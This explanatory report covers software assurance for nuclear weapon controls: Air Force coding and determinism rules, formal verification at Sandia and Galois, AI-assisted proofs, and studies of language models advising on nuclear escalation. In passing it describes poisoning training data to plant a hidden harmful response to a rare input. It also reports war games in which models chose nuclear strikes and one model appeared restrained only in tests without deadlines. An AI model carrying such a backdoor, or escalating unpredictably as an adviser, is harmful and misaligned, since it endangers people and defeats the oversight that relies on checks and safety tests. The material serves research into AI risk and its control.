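The ban on complements makes sense only as a defence against a single fault that changes several bits. If bit errors were independent, complements would be the best choice, because all eight bits would have to flip to turn one pattern into the other. But one fault that inverted every bit, such as a reversed connection, would cause that change. The manual does not explain the ban, but this is the most likely reason for it.

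Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have raised a similar problem with the signals that open strong links. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* calls probability estimates for an accidental signal deceptive because they depend on what other traffic the channel carries. It adds that analysts often neglect dependence between events. In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, Cooper warns that misunderstanding what accident conditions imply can create a false sense of complacency.

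Under the hardware manual, the chance that faults send a prearm signal in normal conditions must be less than one in a million for each aircraft or missile over the system's lifetime. The limit for an inadvertent programmed launch of a land-based missile is one in a trillion. Well-chosen bit patterns help designers meet these limits, but a calculation that assumes independent errors cannot show that a design meets them.

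### Keeping the running program the same

An independent check is of little use if the program changes afterwards. The bit-for-bit comparison shows that the delivered program matches the code the checkers examined, and several coding rules help prevent the program from changing while it runs.

New application software must be in Ada, C or C++. Developers need permission to use assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, and would normally get it for start-up code or time-critical routines. They must also follow an accepted industry coding standard, such as the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association's, which matters because C and C++ make some memory errors easy to commit. Developers modifying an old program must keep its original language unless the safety branch agrees to a change.

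Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of any other program. The processor must help enforce this by marking the memory that holds instructions as read-only and blocking the execution of anything stored as data. Just-in-time compilation, which translates a program into machine instructions as it runs, is also unacceptable. The instructions could vary between runs, so the checkers would have no single program to examine.

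The software must also keep its instructions and data in the same places in memory every time it runs, including after a reset. It may request memory only before or during start-up. Developers must leave out unused code, which could run unexpectedly, and global variables, which any part of a program can change. The Air Force bars general-purpose computers from components that affect critical signals.

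### The determinism rule

The manual has two requirements for determinism. The broader one is that developers of all software that undergoes an NSCCA or the less strict NSATE must follow written coding standards that "mandate deterministic and maintainable execution".

The stricter requirement applies only to software responsible for cancelling a critical signal after human intent is withdrawn, or for issuing a safing command. Such software may not use "any paradigm or abstraction that contributes to non-deterministic execution sequences". The examples include requesting memory during operation, assigning work to different processors as the program runs, and any algorithm that uses random execution. The manual does not mention learned models.

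An execution sequence is the order in which a program carries out its steps. Two runs can give the same answer using different sequences, one of which may cause a long delay or a deadlock, in which two tasks wait for each other forever. The rule is one of several meant to prevent software from locking up. It applies only to cancelling and safing because a delay there could leave a weapon dangerous after the crew has tried to stop, whereas a delayed launch signal is only a reliability fault. Launch software must still follow the broader standard, the fixed memory map and the ban on just-in-time compilation.

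## Mathematical proof of nuclear software

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program or design meets its specification under stated assumptions, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every input and every order of events that the assumptions allow, including ones no tester has thought of, so it is well suited to rules about what must never happen. The Air Force's software manual also calls for proofs from checkers, but these can be much less formal, such as a search of the source code.

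### Why testing falls short

Suppose a weapon controller has ten yes/no inputs, such as switches and sensor readings, and reads all of them at each of five steps. The inputs have 2^10 (1,024) possible combinations at each step, so five steps allow 2^50 sequences, about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years. A sixth step would raise that to more than 36,000 years.

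In practice, testers try only a sample of the 2^50 sequences. If just one sequence triggers a fault, a full day of random testing at the same speed has about one chance in 13,000 of finding it. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues therefore propose formal methods for weapon controls in their 2016 Sandia National Laboratories poster, *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*. In *Formal Methods* (2023), Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues accept testing and simulation for problems like heat transfer but not for digital systems. The likely reason is that heat varies smoothly, so engineers can estimate what happens between two tested temperatures, whereas changing one bit can completely change what a program does.

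A model checker is a program that automatically searches a design for violations of a rule. It examines states instead of input sequences, which avoids most of the work. A state is everything the controller remembers at one moment, together with its current inputs. Many sequences lead to the same state, and a deterministic controller's next step depends only on that state. A controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible memory contents, each of which can occur with 1,024 combinations of inputs. Checking all of these roughly one billion cases would take about 18 minutes at a million a second, and the result holds for sequences of any length.

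However, each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Engineers can group similar states, but model checking still works best on small devices.

### Two consents and a launch signal

Consider a controller that may send a launch signal only while two operators consent. It has two inputs, A and B, each of which is on while one operator consents, and an output called Send. In the notation that many model checkers use, the rule is:

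G (Send → (A ∧ B))

G means "at every moment of every possible run", the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". So whenever the controller is sending, both consents must be on.

An engineer might give the controller three modes. In Waiting, it checks the consents and moves to Ready if both are on. From Ready it moves to Sending, and in Sending it transmits the signal. Three modes and two on/off consents make twelve states. The model checker starts in Waiting with both consents off, lets either operator change their mind at any step, and follows every path. It soon finds this one:

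| Moment | Consent A | Consent B | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | Waiting |
| 2 | on | on | Waiting |
| 3 | on | on | Ready |
| 4 | on | off | Sending |

The second operator withdraws consent just after the check, and the controller sends anyway because it does not check again. A test team that held both switches on throughout would pass this design every time. Engineers call this fault a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

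Removing the Ready mode narrows the gap but does not close it, because an operator could still withdraw consent during the step from Waiting to Sending. A better design makes the output depend directly on the consents, as if both switches were wired into the signal line. The controller then sends only if it is ready and both A and B are on at that moment, so no state breaks the rule.

In the model, the output follows the switches instantly, but a real circuit takes a little time. Engineers have to show that the delay is too short to matter or rewrite the rule to allow a stated delay.

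A controller that never sends anything also satisfies the rule. It captures only the "never" half of what planners want, and the "always" half needs a rule of its own:

G (G (A ∧ B) → F Send)

F means "now or at some later moment". If both consents come on and stay on, the controller must eventually send. Logicians call the "never" rule a safety property and the "always" rule a liveness property. The repaired design meets both, but the liveness property sets no deadline. Engineers would have to add one for missiles that should launch within minutes of an order.

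### Proving the design, then the code

The controller above is only a design, and the program that implements it could still contain mistakes. Adam Wick, a scientist at the verification-tool company Galois, therefore proposed two proofs for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems* (2020). The design proof shows that a protocol, meaning the rules by which machines exchange messages, achieves its goals. The code proof shows that a program follows the protocol. Together, they show that the program achieves those goals. For the two-consent controller, the code proof would rule out a program that saves an old copy of A and keeps using it after the operator has withdrawn consent.

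Wick argued that nuclear command and control systems need proof more than most because engineers can test them less. They run less often than commercial networks, and they will probably matter most when much of their equipment is damaged. Wick's example is an order that can travel by several routes. One network sends data in large blocks of fixed size, a satellite link loses some of what it carries, and if both go down the system falls back on modems and analogue telephone lines. People are bad at working out how such routes interact, and model checkers can go through every combination.

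Tools for the design proof have existed for decades, while those for the code proof are more recent. Galois used its own tool, the Software Analysis Workbench, to verify important parts of Amazon's cloud storage service, and the proofs run again whenever Amazon changes the code. Wick expected rerunning a proof to cost much less than testing a changed program on real hardware. Rerunning proofs could reduce the work of rechecking nuclear software after small changes.

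Wick asked the designers of future systems to provide a description of the system's goals and an executable specification, which defines the protocol precisely enough for a computer to run it. The goals are usually already written in English. An executable specification removes ambiguities in the English, shows that the system can be built, and gives testers correct answers to check against. Wick thought such a specification especially valuable for systems that several countries share, where a small translation error could be disastrous.

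This was a proposal, and Wick conceded that engineers were still some way from completely specifying and verifying a complex system. Wick advised using existing tools where they fit and writing the specifications now, so that better tools could use them later.

### Weapon controllers at Sandia

Sandia has taken mathematical proof furthest in published work on the weapons themselves. *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compares a weapon's controls to a dishwasher's, because most of them are simple and fairly easy to analyse. The requirements for safety, security and reliability are harder to handle, because they are numerous, complex and of the always/never kind. Formal methods suit such devices well, since a simple controller has few enough states to check and the stakes justify the effort.

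In Sandia's method, called refinement, engineers begin with an abstract design and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version does nothing the previous one ruled out. For example, the abstract version might let a device change mode at any time, while the detailed version lets it do so only at certain temperatures. These proofs preserve every rule about what the device must never do, but they may not preserve rules about what it must always do, because a device that does nothing at all can pass the same test. Morris Wright and colleagues acknowledge that some security and reliability properties need stronger forms of refinement.

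They describe the process for firmware, the software built into a weapon component, roughly as follows:

1. An analyst reads the system specification, which is a Word document, and translates it by hand into a diagram of states that a computer can simulate.
2. The analyst converts the diagram into QSpec, Sandia's own specification language.
3. The team treats the more detailed device specification in the same way and uses two model checkers to prove that it refines the system specification.
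4. A tool turns the device specification into statements about the C code, and another tool, Frama-C, helps to prove that the code satisfies them.
5. CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the C code into machine instructions.

The chain has weak points at both ends. If the analyst misreads a sentence in the Word document, everything after it may be a valid proof of the wrong rule. At the other end, Morris Wright and colleagues point out that no proof covers the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code into one program, or the preprocessor, which edits the source code before compilation. The standard C library has no proof either. They also write that a specification for a complex weapon system is more likely than not to contain deadlocks or race conditions, so the fault in the two-consent controller could easily be in the specification.

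Weapons must also stay safe in fires, crashes and radiation, when the hardware may not work as designed. Sandia's researchers simulate the damaged circuit, find which bits change, and add those changes to the formal model. The model then lets a broken logic gate give any output and a broken sensor give any reading. If a "never" rule still holds in this enlarged model, that damage cannot break it. This partly answers the objection to probability estimates that assume independent bit errors, because the rule holds however the errors occur, as long as the model includes them.

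### A drone, a kernel and deliberate attack

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a project to build drone software that could withstand attackers deliberately looking for weak points. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) is the final report on the project, known as SMACCM. The team modelled the drone's whole software architecture and proved its main security properties. It wrote the components in languages that rule out common memory errors, ran them on a verified kernel called seL4 and generated the finished software automatically from the model.

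In the demonstration on a small quadcopter, an attack on an unsecured version succeeded and an attack on the secured version failed. The team then moved the technology to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, which flew with it in 2015 and 2017. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the drone software earned the label "unhackable" after extensive red-teaming, in which friendly experts play the attackers. Rockwell Collins makes the narrower and more defensible claim that the software is provably secure against many classes of cyber-attack. The proofs cover attacks nobody tried, which tests cannot do.

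A kernel is the core of an operating system and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Verifying the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). For the SMACCM project, the proof of the kernel's security properties extended down to the machine instructions. In a weapon system, harmless programs might not have to undergo the Air Force's strictest check if there is strong evidence that the kernel keeps them out of a critical program's memory.

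Armstrong and colleagues suspect that designing software to be proved correct also makes it more robust in ways nobody has proved. In one set of random tests, researchers found hundreds of errors in mainstream C compilers but none in CompCert's core. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, received some formal analysis only after it was designed, and it appears no more robust than its rivals. But these are only a few cases, and teams that choose formal methods may already be more careful.

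### Research and weapons in service

None of this shows that any deployed American nuclear weapon runs formally verified code. Morris Wright and colleagues list the firmware process among Sandia's current capabilities but do not name a weapon that uses the resulting firmware. They also ask for outside research on most of the steps, including proofs that connect specifications to code. Wick reported that the Air Force and other parts of the Pentagon had used code-proof tools on some of their most critical systems, but did not say that any of these were nuclear.

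The same uncertainty applies to chips. Sandia's method for the processor is well advanced, but in 2023 engineers were still translating specifications by hand for other parts of the controller and checking those parts with both model checking and random tests.

Britain has published less. Armstrong and colleagues list the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds British warheads, and France's atomic energy commission among the collaborators interested in their design language, but this does not show that either has verified a warhead's software. *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study for control systems in the nuclear sector, in which professional engineers used commercial tools to go from written requirements to verified code and recorded the hours it took. The problem came from an openly published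 exercise, and the paper does not connect it with weapons.

### What AI has changed

Formal verification takes so much work, as it did for seL4, that engineers have used it only for a few small programs. Until recently, AI models did little to reduce that work. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports that the best model tested on Verina, a 2025 benchmark, was OpenAI's o4-mini, which produced a successful proof on the first attempt for only 3.6 percent of tasks. Soon after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described the agent as surprisingly good at proof but still needing an expert to manage the work.

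Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026 its Claude model, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

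The proofs cover 239 small test programs that developers already used to feed random data to the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). The proofs apply to a model of one kind of processor, RISC-V, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory and doing one thing at a time. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries or show that the libraries compute the right answers. A similar proof about the launch controller would show that it never crashes, but would not show that it never sends with one consent missing, unless somebody had written that rule into the test.

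A small program checks the 180 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof an ideal task for AI, since the checker rejects every invalid step and the model has to try again. The checker could itself contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of the checker for Lean, a popular proof language, in several programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to be in every version.

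An operating system is harder to verify than a test program. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used in teaching, with the help of Claude Code. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code and runs on several processor cores at once, so the proof has to cover every order in which the cores might act. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in the kernel. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is little more than half a person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties and seL4's team had to develop many of its methods.

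Kaashoek and Zeldovich still did much of the thinking. They planned the proof and helped design its intermediate steps, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem is also a safety property, which again corresponds to the "never" half of the nuclear requirement but not the "always" half. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or a permitted error message, but the proof does not guarantee that it prints anything.

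With AI, proving that software meets its specification now takes less work than writing the specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must still define how a program should behave before an AI system can verify it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. Reasoning through informal proofs, the model found 8 bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Newer models had seen some of the older bugs in training, but that would have helped in both conditions, so it cannot easily explain the gap.

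With another method, ordinary code review, a later version of the model found 15 of the bugs without being given the rules, up from 11. AI may therefore get better at inferring what a program is meant to do. But for a nuclear weapon, someone with authority still has to decide whether the inferred rule is right. None of these projects involved nuclear software.

### What a proof assumes

A proof can depend on very specific conditions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that follows a program from start to finish on the type of processor found in most PCs. It assumes one particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The proof still holds if the program crashes before its main part begins. Each condition is reasonable, but an engineer who moved the program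 to another machine would have to check them all again.

Hardware assumptions can be wrong even when they come from an authoritative source. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors and found a bug in it. If a model differs from the real chip, a program can be proved correct and still fail in use.

Wick therefore recommended testing the assumptions alongside every proof. One method is the known-answer test, in which engineers run the program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known from trusted software. This can expose errors in the specification as well as the model, because a program that follows a wrong specification will give the wrong answer. For the most critical nuclear systems, Wick's ideal was a chain of verified parts from the hardware through the start-up software, kernel and drivers to the application. Tests at each link would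 let an independent auditor check the assumptions.

To deal with the compiler, engineers can either use a verified one, such as CompCert, or prove properties of the machine instructions directly, as Leip, Anthropic, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich all did. Because such a proof applies to the instructions the weapon would run, it would also protect against a corrupted compiler, which the Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison can miss.

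Software that a proof assumes is correct deserves particular attention. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified. Another AI agent attacked it with more than 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the application code. It did find a serious memory error in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash an unverified part of lean-zip. The proofs still held because they did not cover the code containing either fault.

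Reviewers can see what a proof leaves out by listing all its assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation did this for a virtual RISC-V processor. Besides the usual assumptions, such as a correct proof checker, the developers had assumed that memory behaved consistently and that certain lookup tables were right. An NSCCA team could require such a list from any developer who offers a proof as evidence, then test each item.

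Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that passed its proof seven years earlier and no longer passes with the latest version of the tool, although the code is still correct. Ochem, who works for the toolmaker AdaCore, estimated that repairing the proof by hand would take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. Some nuclear software stays in service for decades, so its owners would have to preserve the old proof tools or keep repairing the proofs.

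## Determinism, predictability and AI models

A learned model can be just as deterministic as a hand-written launch controller, so determinism alone cannot explain why engineers trust the controller more. Arguments about AI in nuclear command often run together four properties of a program:

- deterministic: it always gives the same output for the same input and starting state;
- predictable: people can foresee the output without running it;
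- verified: somebody has proved that it meets its specification;
- right: its output fits the world.

A program can be deterministic but not predictable, or predictable but not proven to meet its specification, and even a proven program can give a wrong result. A hash function, for example, turns any file into a short string of digits, which engineers use to check that nobody has altered the file. It gives the same string for the same file every time, but nobody can say what the string will be without running the function. An alarm that sounds when a heat reading passes 100 is predictable, because anyone who knows the reading knows what the alarm should do. Without a proof, the code may still hide a fault, such as failing on a reading too large for the memory set aside for it. Even if an engineer proves that the alarm sounds above 100 and at no other time, a forest fire can set it off, so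 the alarm can meet its specification and give a false warning.

A program can also be predictable without being deterministic. For example, a program that estimates an average from a random sample gives a slightly different answer on each run, but people can foresee roughly what it will be. A learned model might recognise missiles correctly more often than the alarm does and still be neither predictable nor verified.

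### Why language models vary

A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple steps. Training sets its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies. Once developers freeze the weights, the same input should always give the same output. The network can still be unpredictable, because nobody can foresee the result of billions of multiplications by reading the weights, and a small change to the input sometimes changes the answer.

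Language models often vary because their developers add randomness on purpose. At each step the network gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a score, and a separate routine draws one at random. If word *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two words are possible, "wait" with a score of 2 and "strike" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the routine picks "wait" 73 percent of the time and "strike" 27 percent. At 0.5, the figures are 88 and 12 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the routine always picks "wait". Developers can therefore remove this randomness by always taking the highest score, or by starting the random-number generator from the same value each time.

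Rounding causes a smaller variation. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition, the type of chip and the version of the software, though this usually makes the system slower. They could do all of this for a military system that runs on its own hardware.

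These measures make the answer repeatable, but they do not make it predictable or correct. If a slight rewording of the question reversed the two scores, the same model at zero temperature would output "strike" every time.

### A learned model under the Air Force's rules

The Department of the Air Force's software manual defines software to include external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does. A neural network's weights would almost certainly count, so checkers would have to examine both the weights and the short program that runs them.

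The weights would fail the requirement for auditable source code. The manual says that all source code, including code that another program generates, should be "intelligible and easily audited". A reviewer could not audit billions of numbers this way, though ordinary code written by an AI coding agent could pass because a reviewer can read it. A description of how the developers trained the model would not be enough, because checkers are not allowed to rely on documentation alone. The strictest check, the NSCCA, also has to look for sabotage. Somebody who tampered with the training data could plant a harmful response to one rare input, and reviewers could not find it by reading code.

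Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. They contrast this with arms control, where inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons.

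On its own, a learned model would also fail the requirement for explicit preconditions. In a hand-written program, a reviewer can find the line that checks each precondition for a prearm signal. A trained network might behave as if it checked for consent, and might pass a million tests, but the reviewer would have no such line to examine. Designers could meet the requirement by placing ordinary code between the model and the weapon, although that code can check whether a switch is on but not whether an attack is real.

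The traceability requirement is easier to meet, at least in part. Checkers must trace general safety objectives to detailed requirements, and those requirements to the procedures that verify them. For a learned model, they could link a requirement, such as not mistaking a space launch for an attack, to a set of recorded launches, but they could not trace it to the weights that fulfil it. They would probably have to repeat every test after any retraining, because a change to the weights might affect any behaviour.

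| Requirement | Could a learned model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Same output for the same input | Yes, with frozen weights and a fixed order of arithmetic |
| No change to the program in service | Yes if frozen, but not if it keeps learning |
| Delivered copy identical to the checked copy | Yes for the file of weights, though recreating it exactly from the training data would be hard |
| Auditable source code | No |
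| Explicit preconditions | Only with ordinary code around it |
| Traceable requirements | As far as the tests, but not to the weights |

Unlike much ordinary software, a small neural network usually carries out the same steps for every input, so engineers can work out how long it will take to run. A language model that generates text until it produces a stop token has no fixed running time.

### What engineers can prove about a neural network

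Engineers can prove some facts about a network without understanding how it works. Suppose a tiny network compares a satellite reading, *x*, with a radar reading, *y*, both between 0 and 1. Two artificial neurons produce a score for how much the readings disagree:

score = max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

An engineer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds the largest value of each neuron separately. Each can reach 1, so the method gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. Splitting the problem into two cases works better. If *x* is at least as large as *y*, the second neuron gives zero and the score cannot exceed 1. If *y* is larger, the first neuron gives zero and the limit is again 1. The score therefore stays below 1.5 for every possible pair of readings.

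Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300, or about 10^90. Verification tools avoid most of the work by ruling out large groups of cases together. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved rules about experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 neurons of this kind. By 2025, tools could handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but mostly for narrow rules, such as that slight changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. Large language models are far bigger, and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights. Fujimoto and Benz wrote in 2026 that AI still lacked verification methods, like those of arms control, that could detect harmful outcomes before they happen.

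The lack of a specification is a harder problem than size. Nobody can write a formula that defines which patterns of pixels show a real missile launch. If such a formula existed, a learned model would be unnecessary. Engineers can prove that a network gives the same answer when an image becomes slightly noisier, but if that answer is wrong for the original image, it will also be wrong for the noisier ones.

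### Proposed uses and what is in service

Most proposals would use AI to inform people, not to launch weapons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear weapons, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control and would greatly help early warning, as long as the decision to use nuclear weapons stays with the president.

In sensor fusion, a model would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that this might be faster and more accurate, which could give a president a few more minutes. Agahi describes existing American warning systems as semi-automated and sees room for AI in processing, verifying and presenting the data. But fusion could weaken the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must agree. If one model interprets both and people see only its conclusion, a single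 error in the model can affect both readings.

Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and planning, at least outside nuclear operations. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used it for both in recent operations in Iran. They said AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" for now, although work continued on using it to defend nuclear command systems against cyberattack.

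Official plans suggest that this could change. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking its command systems relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and that one of its five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and control. In Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, lists integrating AI alongside modernising nuclear command. In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a journalist infers from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems meant to predict a launch, and argues that this could encourage pre-emptive strikes. No official in these accounts confirms that such a system is in service.

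A model could also advise leaders. Vaddi suggested that it might recommend options, track which targets had already been destroyed, or help planners find targets that conventional weapons could hit instead of nuclear ones. Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that strategists already use models in decision support, but that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

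None of these officials and researchers reports that a government has given an AI model authority to launch. Vaddi did imagine autonomous weapons finding their own targets after a president approved a general plan. He said no American nuclear delivery system can do this now, but that people might see benefits in it in 30 years.

### Multiple-choice tests of nuclear advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models advise states on nuclear decisions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers varied the country seeking advice and added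 sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM.

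The same model often gave different answers to the same question:

| Model | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

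Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1 and shuffled the options each time, so these figures reflect both random sampling and any effect of the options' order. Order probably mattered less, because the models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance.

A developer could make all five answers match by fixing the order and removing the randomness, but this would hide the problem without solving it. Seventy-eight percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A repeatable version would give the same answer to a given prompt every time, and its users would not see how easily it might have given another. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

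The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A change caused by wording alone is harder to justify. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM.

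Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than human advisers. The fixed options also left out some answers the models would have given. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Across all four subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined or qualified the listed options.

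### War games between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let models play against each other and got more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's current choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

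Payne reports that models carried out limited (tactical) nuclear strikes in 95 percent of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so it would have looked restrained in a safety test that set no deadline.

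The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. Some prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, intelligence reports warned of an imminent enemy strike, and the prompt included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The 95 percent figure may also include threats, because it appears to count every option from a limited strike upwards, and two of those options are warnings of a strategic attack.

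The game also included random accidents. On 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level moves, the program replaced the model's choice with one up to three steps more severe. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that this happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and the game ended before the model could respond. Payne acknowledges that only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack.

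Much of the difference between 95 percent and less than 2 percent comes from what the two studies count. Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If the players chose nuclear use on 1.9 percent of moves, and each move were independent, about 45 percent of games would still include it (1 − 0.981^31). According to the LessWrong post, no model in Payne's study took actions at or above the tactical level on more than 11 percent of moves. The highest rates per decision in the two studies therefore differ by a factor of about six, not fifty.

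The cause of the remaining escalation is unclear. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players avoided war over a border dispute, and avoided it again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that goals drive escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either the goals or the way players chose moves could explain the results.

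Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models fail to de-escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models show how models behave but provide little evidence of how human leaders would.

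Role play raises a similar doubt, because a model might escalate to fit its part. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, and that the three behaved very differently with the same prompts. The prompts are therefore unlikely to explain everything, but they could still raise escalation across all three. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before.

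These studies are weak evidence about how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real command centre, where the prompts, data and tools would differ. They are stronger evidence that the advice is hard to predict, because it changed with deadlines, goals and wording, sometimes drastically. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each complete system as its users would run it.

### An AI adviser and a verified gate

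Designers can limit the damage an unpredictable model could do by dividing the system in two. The model gives advice, and a small verified program acts as a gate for critical signals. A design that follows the Air Force's principles could work like this:

1. The model analyses sensor data or plans on its own computer and displays a recommendation.
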